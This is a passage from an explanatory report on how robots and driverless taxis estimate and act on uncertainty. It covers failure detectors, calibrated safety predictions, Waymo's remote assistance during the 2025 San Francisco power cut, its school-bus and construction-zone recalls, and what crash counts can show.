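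VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object, so that the robot can choose a response. For new tasks in simulation, the correct type was among its top three predictions 60% of the time, compared with 43% for random guesses. In two demonstrations, one on the real arm, the alarm paused the robot, and the robot succeeded after a correction. The researchers did not measure how often this works.

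Other detectors combine or refine these signals. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes one that raises an alarm if either of two scores is too high. One score detects erratic movements, and the other can rise before the robot behaves erratically. Combining them catches more failures but also produces more false alarms. If each score alone had a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate could reach 10%. *SAFECAST* (2026) examines whether training and calibrating a detector on deliberately altered scenes makes it more robust to new conditions.

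*FailureSpot* (2026) tests a detector on seven tasks after training it on three. Podolinsky and colleagues built their own version of the detector, which scored 20% on new tasks in simulation, no better than random alarms. The original code was not public, so their version may perform worse than the original.

### False alarms and missed failures

The conformal thresholds in SAFE limit only false alarms, so a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies that limit. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore added a second requirement, a minimum share of failures detected early, and tested each possible threshold against both. If the calibration data do not show that any threshold meets both requirements, the method returns none.

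The test is strict enough that, with 80 successful calibration attempts and a 20% limit on false alarms, a threshold passes only if it caused at most 6 false alarms (7.5%). The next table compares this rule with an ordinary conformal threshold on the simulated tasks, across 14 splits of the tasks into seen and unseen.

| Rule | Limit on false alarms | Divisions with a threshold | False alarms, seen tasks | Early detections, seen tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | Early detections, unseen tasks |
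|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both requirements | 20% | 7 of 14 | 10% | 58% | 16% | 37% |
| Conformal | 20% | 14 of 14 | 19% | 73% | 37% | 62% |
| Conformal | 10% | 14 of 14 | 9% | 53% | 16% | 35% |

Podolinsky and colleagues' rule stays within its limit on unseen tasks far more often than the conformal one, mainly because it starts out more cautious. The last row shows that an ordinary conformal threshold with a limit of 10% gives almost the same results. The new rule's real advantages are that it also guarantees a minimum detection rate, at least on tasks like those used for calibration, and that it can show when the data are insufficient. With a 10% limit on false alarms, it could not certify a useful threshold for any of the 14 divisions.

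The two requirements together also give a lower limit on the share of alarms that are genuine. If a share π of attempts fail, the detector catches at least a share β of those failures, and it raises false alarms in at most a share α of the successes, then the genuine share is at least

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

In the tests, about 58% of attempts failed. With β = 35% and α = 20%, at least 71% of alarms are genuine, but that figure depends on how often the robot fails. For a robot good enough to sell, which might fail in 1 attempt out of 100, the guaranteed minimum with the same detector would be only 1.7%. As robots become more reliable, detectors need lower false-alarm rates for their alarms to be worth acting on.

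### Predicting whether a camera-driven car will stay safe

End-to-end driving raises the same difficulty, because it produces no list of detected objects to check. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) used only recent images and steering commands to predict the chance that such a car would still be safe a set number of frames later. They tested this on a simulated racing car, which counted as safe while it was on the track, and a small physical car, which counted as safe while it stayed in the right-hand lane.

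The simplest of their predictors computes a probability directly from images. Others first forecast a compressed version of what the camera will see, then predict whether that future scene is safe. The researchers corrected the probabilities on held-out data, using methods such as the isotonic regression described earlier. The results below are for their most elaborate forecasting model. The last column shows how often it labelled a situation safe when the car ended up off the track or out of its lane.

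| Car | Frames ahead | Calibration error before correction | Calibration error after correction | Unsafe cases labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 60 | 1.4 points | 0.1 points | 18% |
| Simulated | 120 | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | 27% |
| Simulated | 180 | 5.2 points | 0.02 points | 36% |
| Physical | 30 | 6.6 points | 0.4 points | 32% |
| Physical | 60 | 12.3 points | 7.4 points | 35% |
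| Physical | 90 | 22.1 points | 14.6 points | 42% |

In simulation, the corrected probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, yet the model labelled up to 36% of the unsafe cases safe. Both results are possible because a predictor can correctly give a group of situations a 60% chance of safety, and a rule that labels everything above 50% safe will then be wrong in 40% of them. Mao and colleagues conclude that predicting a probability is a more suitable task than predicting a yes or no. This is sensible, because a planner can slow down in response to a 60% chance of safety, but the label "safe" gives it no reason to.

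On the physical car, the correction worked well only for the shortest forecast. At 90 frames, the average gap was still almost 15 points, which is too large for a planner that has to distinguish a 95% chance of staying in the lane from an 85% chance.

Mao and colleagues also used conformal prediction to bound the error in the predicted probabilities. The bound averaged 6 percentage points for the physical car and 9 for the simulated one, and it held at least 95% of the time on average. If the predicted chance of safety is 97%, a bound of 6 points puts the true chance between 91% and 100%. This range applies to the average over a group of similar predictions, not to each one, and it is far too wide to confirm that the risk of leaving the lane is below 1 in 1,000.

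The network that checks for safety also made more errors on forecast images because they look different from real ones. It labelled 0.4% of unsafe scenes safe when judging real images from the simulated car, but 53% when judging badly distorted forecasts. The researchers reduced the 53% to 7% by adjusting the network during use. For each forecast image, the software makes several altered copies, for example by rotating them or changing the contrast, and adjusts the network towards giving the same confident answer for all of them. This needs no labels, but without labels nothing checks whether the answer is correct. On the physical car, the same adjustment reduced the error from 18% to 9%.

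The study measured the predictions without letting the car act on them. The method also needs many examples of unsafe driving, which are easy to collect with a toy car but not with a full-sized car on a public road. The team labelled more than 10,000 images for the toy car in 5 to 10 hours.

### Safety rules that depend on the situation

In the driving study, people defined in advance what counted as unsafe. A robot in a hospital or an office cannot rely on a fixed definition, since a clear stretch of floor becomes unsafe when someone puts a wet-floor sign on it. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to write the rules as the robot moves. From the camera image, the model might generate the rule that the robot can drive on the floor but must avoid the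 area around the sign.

A second model finds the floor and the sign in the image, and a depth camera places them on a grid of the surroundings. The system counts how often it has marked each cell safe or unsafe. A cell marked safe 18 times and unsafe twice has an estimated 90% chance of being safe. Cells below a set threshold are off limits, and a safety filter changes the robot's movement commands as little as possible to keep it out of them.

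If the model does not recognise a sign in one image, it will probably not recognise it in the next image of the same spot. Treating those images as independent evidence would push the estimated chance of safety towards 100% while the model keeps missing the sign. Ravichandran and colleagues address this by setting aside part of the permitted risk for situations in which the model cannot detect the hazard at all, and by assuming cautious detection rates for the rest. For instance, if the total permitted risk is 5% and the model cannot detect the hazard in 2% of situations, the robot has 3% left for ordinary missed detections. The 2% is hard to justify for a building the robot has never entered.

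The system prevented nearly five times as many unsafe plans as methods that did not reason about the situation. The filter's guarantee holds only if the system recognises a hazard before the robot reaches it. It does not apply if, for example, the system detects a wet-floor sign only once the robot is on the wet floor.

### What the estimates must still achieve

Sinha and colleagues set out three requirements for uncertainty estimates in general-purpose robots. The first is calibration, including in situations unlike the training data. KnowNo's plans met their targets in scenarios from the same source as its calibration data. Results for vision-language-action models on unseen tasks are much weaker. Thresholds set on familiar tasks produced about twice the intended rate of false alarms on new ones, and detection on real robot arms was close to chance.

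The second requirement is that the uncertainty be relevant to the task. The FAIL-Detect scores respond to anything unusual, whether or not it affects what the robot is doing. A robot should still pick up a cup when the tablecloth is new, but it should lift a jar differently if the lid is slightly loose.

The third is that the robot can act on the estimate. It might withdraw, ask a question or explore further, and its developers might use the estimate to decide what data to collect next. KnowNo is the clearest success here because the robot can ask a person to choose from its set of remaining options. A failure score of 0.8 is much less useful to that person. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot that asks for help too readily can overwhelm people, and that uncertainty alone is unlikely to reveal every dangerous situation.

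They also describe robots whose movements don't match their stated reasoning. A robot might correctly plan to pick up a bag of crisps but then crush it. Well-calibrated confidence in the plan would not reveal the mismatch, so combining KnowNo's questions with a vision-language-action model would still leave the movements unchecked.

The failure detectors are also limited as safety devices because they learn to predict whether the robot will complete its task. Putting the metal bowl in the microwave as instructed counts as a success, even though it is dangerous, and gently missing a mushroom counts as a failure. Sinha and colleagues call for safety measures that grade failures by severity. Training a detector on such grades would require many recorded examples of serious harm, and collecting them with real robots could put people at risk.

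## Driverless taxi fleets: requests for help, recalls and crash counts

Driverless taxis send requests for help to remote centres, where a small staff supports a whole fleet, whereas the kitchen robot that Ren and colleagues tested had a person on hand to answer its questions. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the leading driverless taxi operator in the United States. Its filings show how its cars handle uncertainty in daily service, and how remote support failed when hundreds of them were uncertain at once.

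### What operators disclose about doubt

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven operators of driverless vehicles how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information or advice. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

According to Motional's letter, a taxi that encounters something unusual, such as odd traffic controls at a pick-up point, comes to a safe stop and sends the remote centre a description and a proposed plan. An agent in Las Vegas approves the plan or suggests another. The car carries out the chosen plan only if its own software assesses the manoeuvre as safe at that moment. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone.

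Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that they advise the cars but do not drive them, and that only a US-based response team can move a stopped car. Waymo (2026) puts the median one-way connection delay at 150 milliseconds from US centres and 250 from abroad. These figures exclude the time an agent takes to become free and work out the answer, which can be far longer.

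In these documents, Aurora, Motional and Waymo describe what their vehicles do, but give no error rate and no confidence threshold that triggers those actions. The link between a request for help and a computed uncertainty is therefore an inference. A fixed rule, such as asking for help whenever a road is closed, would look the same to an outside observer.

Markey also asked how often vehicles request help and how often the answer changes the vehicle's plan. The second figure would help show whether the vehicles' doubts are justified. If agents approve 99 plans out of 100 unchanged, either the cars ask too often or the agents approve too readily. Aurora said only that the frequency varies, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, called the figures confidential. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and account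 for about 6% now. These are shares of all sessions, so they do not show whether the cars ask for help less often overall.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and the delayed answers added to congestion.

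Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars at first crossed the dark junctions without much difficulty, The Voice of San Francisco reported. By evening, he said, they were meeting far more of these junctions, and their requests for help overloaded the remote staff. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

Most of the public figures come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing that includes numbers Waymo disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the outage area. They stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, an average of about two stops per car. The car eventually drove on in 96% of these cases, which leaves up to 64 cars that someone had to retrieve.

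One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a city transit vehicle for 41. Emergency dispatchers trying to get the cars moved called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. According to an official summary of the hearing by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in requests for help from its cars also delayed answers on the hotline.

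Waymo noted in its filing that it cannot always tell whether a car needed the agent's help to proceed, so it is unclear how many of the stops were necessary. Many cars may have waited for approval when they would have proceeded correctly without it.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the power cut, it began sending cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This addresses the cause, because the cars were all uncertain about much the same thing, and knowing about the outage resolved most of that uncertainty. However, it also removes a check. If a camera fails to detect a working red light, the outage information could make the car more likely to treat the signal as dark.

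### Why the remote staff could not keep up

Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help at random moments, once an hour on average, and an agent needs one minute to answer. The request rate and the answer time are invented. The 70 agents then receive an average of 50 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation is √50, or about 7, and more than 70 requests arrive in fewer than 1% of minutes. The agents soon catch up after those minutes.

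Now suppose the lights go out, and the 829 cars in the outage area each ask once for every five minutes of driving. The other 2,171 cars ask as often as before. Requests start to arrive at 202 a minute, nearly three times what the agents can handle. A car that is waiting asks nothing further, so the queue stops growing once new requests match the agents' capacity:

829 / (5 + w) + 2,171 / (60 + w) = 70

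Here w is the number of minutes between a request and its answer, and the solution is about 15. Cars in the outage area would spend three quarters of their time stopped. If the agents took requests in order, a car in Phoenix with an ordinary question would also wait about 15 minutes.

Doubling the staff would cut the wait to about 3 minutes. If the affected cars asked for help every half hour instead of every five minutes, the queue would disappear with no extra staff. Waymo's outage update also works by making cars ask less often.

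The example is more severe than the real evening. The 1,593 long stops averaged 2.4 a minute, which 70 agents could handle unless each stop took an agent almost half an hour. The requests may have been concentrated in a few hours, or many more cars may have received an answer within two minutes and so are not in the count. Only some of the agents may have been able to take these requests. Waymo did not disclose enough to show which of these explanations, if any, is correct.

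The calculation also assumes that each car can leave once an agent answers its request. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents released them mattered. Remote assistance that handles each car separately is poorly suited to choosing that order.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That description fits the staffing and the late suspension, but the rule that made the cars request help was part of the software, and Waymo has since changed it. The city's filing also describes an earlier warning sign from June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline during an emergency, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

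### Cars that passed stopped school buses

The cars in San Francisco stopped when they could have kept going, but around school buses they kept going when they should have stopped. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off.

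Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the fault behind its December recall of 3,067 cars. The cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes classified itself as obstructing the bus and drove on to clear the path.

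In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then continued. Waymo traced the fault in October and updated the cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions.

This looks more like a confident error than a failure to handle uncertainty. The car had already recognised the bus and was yielding to it, and there is no request for help in the report. A wrong prediction and a badly ranked priority then overrode the correct response. But according to the report, the software determined that the car "may be impeding" the bus. If "may" meant a low probability, the planner acted on it even though staying still would have done little harm. The report gives no probability, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

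An incident on 12 January 2026, after the fix, had a different cause. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading children and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

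In this case the car did register a doubt and did ask, but the answer was wrong. An agent's answer is evidence with an error rate of its own. Suppose the car's software had put the probability of active signals at 90%, and agents give the wrong answer 1 time in 100. After a "No", the probability is

(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99)

or about 8%. With the losses used earlier for the pedestrian at the kerb, that is more than enough reason to stay put if active signals mean a child may step out. The NTSB's account does not give the car's own estimate. All seven operators told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and Senator Markey's office says this case casts doubt on that.

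The violations continued. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by 24 November 2025, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, 2025). By mid-January the district's count was 24 (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 cars, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the totals are confidential and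 quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

A majority of violations after the fix does not by itself show that the fix failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks and almost a year has passed since the update. At a constant weekly rate, well over half the violations would fall in the later period. The useful measure is violations per encounter with a stopped bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for the number of such encounters for every car, and for the criteria by which the software or a remote agent decides that a car may proceed. With those figures, NHTSA could compare the rates before and after the update. It could also separate errors by the software from errors by remote agents.

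### Construction zones and flooded roads

Two other recalls in 2026 concerned how cars respond to hazards they have only partly recognised. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 cars that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. In six cases in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the zones, gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

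Waymo restricted freeway driving until it updated the software in June. The new version recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight, and slows the car when it detects that it "may be" in one. This slowing is the clearest example in Waymo's documents of a car reducing speed because of uncertainty. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered a construction zone.

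The other recall involved cars that slowed for standing water on faster roads but might not stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. On 20 April, an empty car reached an impassable flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit.

The seven cars on 18 May also show that wrong answers, like requests for help, can be correlated. Seven copies of the same software can easily make the same mistake on the same day, which would be unlikely for seven human drivers.

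### Judging a fleet by its crashes

A regulator can avoid the question of what the software computes and simply count crashes. If fatal events occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. A fleet must therefore drive

n = 3 / r

miles without a fatal event to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below r. In 2013, American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles. With the slightly higher 2016 rate that Reid and colleagues used, the answer is 254 million.

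This distance is the minimum because it assumes no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and two deaths raise it to about 580 million. Meeting the requirement would show only that the fleet is no worse than the average driver. Measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20% either way requires data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

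According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about 2 million a week that autumn. At that pace, the total would have reached about 245 million by early December 2026, and the true figure is probably higher because the fleet has grown. Waymo is therefore close to the distance at which a record without deaths would be meaningful evidence of safety. However, whether its record is free of deaths depends on which deaths are counted. If a speeding driver hits a stationary robotaxi and dies, the death is included in a count of all deaths in crashes involving the fleet, but not in a count of deaths the fleet caused.

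Injuries are more common than deaths, so their rate can be estimated sooner. *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) quotes a statement from Waymo that its cars have "twelve times fewer" injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Suppose human drivers would have had 80 such crashes over the same distance and Waymo had 7. Allowing for chance, the true number for Waymo could be anywhere between about 3 and 14, so the reduction would still be at least 80%.

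The human crash rate used for comparison is a bigger source of error than chance. It must come from similar streets at similar hours, because a taxi in a city centre meets many more pedestrians per mile than a car on a rural highway. People often do not report minor crashes, whereas operators of driverless cars must report theirs to NHTSA. Counting only police-reported human crashes would therefore make humans look safer than they are, and adjusting for unreported crashes requires an estimate that can be wrong in either direction. Waymo made the comparison itself, so outside researchers should check these choices before anyone relies on the factor of twelve.

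### What crash counts miss

Crash counts reflect every part of the system: the detector, planner, remote staff and other drivers. A calibration test of the detector could not have predicted the backlog in San Francisco or the wrong answer from Michigan, but if either had caused a crash, the count would have included it.

Crash counts can miss dangerous behavior. The documents record no collision from any of the 12 cited school-bus violations, and a stalled car that delays an ambulance doesn't add to the count either. A fleet could regularly pass stopped school buses and keep an excellent crash record until a child stepped in front of one of its cars. Crash counts also don't explain the crashes that do happen. A Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, which adds one to the count but does not show whether the software detected the child late or predicted the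 child's path wrongly.

The count is also slow to reflect changes. The table shows how many deaths to expect if Waymo's cars were as dangerous as the average driver, and the probability that there would be none. The second row assumes nine weeks at 2 million miles a week. The third assumes that each car in the new city drives about 650 miles a week, the average for Waymo's cars in late 2025.

| Driving | Miles | Expected deaths | Chance of none |
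|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's whole record up to July 2025 | 100 million | 1.09 | 34% |
| The release with the school-bus fault | 18 million | 0.20 | 82% |
| 100 cars in a new city for one year | 3.4 million | 0.04 | 96% |

Even if the faulty release had been five times as deadly as a human driver, there would have been a 37% chance that it caused no deaths before Waymo replaced it. The earlier 100 million miles would not help show that the release was safe, because new software restarts the count, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued. Moving to a new city also restarts it. The 100 cars in the last row would need about 80 years to drive 275 million miles.

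Claims Journal reported in October 2026 that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars. At the same weekly mileage per car, that fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 21 weeks. The first cars received a correction to the 20 August release only 11 weeks after it came out, so even the larger fleet would often be running new software before it had driven enough miles to assess the old version's death rate.

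Tests of individual components can reveal problems before a release reaches the road. If new software wrongly drives on at 1 stopped school bus in 100, replaying 300 varied recordings of such stops gives a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, by the same formula. Engineers can also check the software's predictions. If it gives a 90% probability that a bus is waiting for the car to move, and the bus has its stop arm out nearly every time, the prediction is badly calibrated in the situation where it matters. Engineers can run the same tests on recordings from a new city before the first car arrives there. But someone has to think to include school buses, and a replay of the driving software alone would not include an agent who answers "No".
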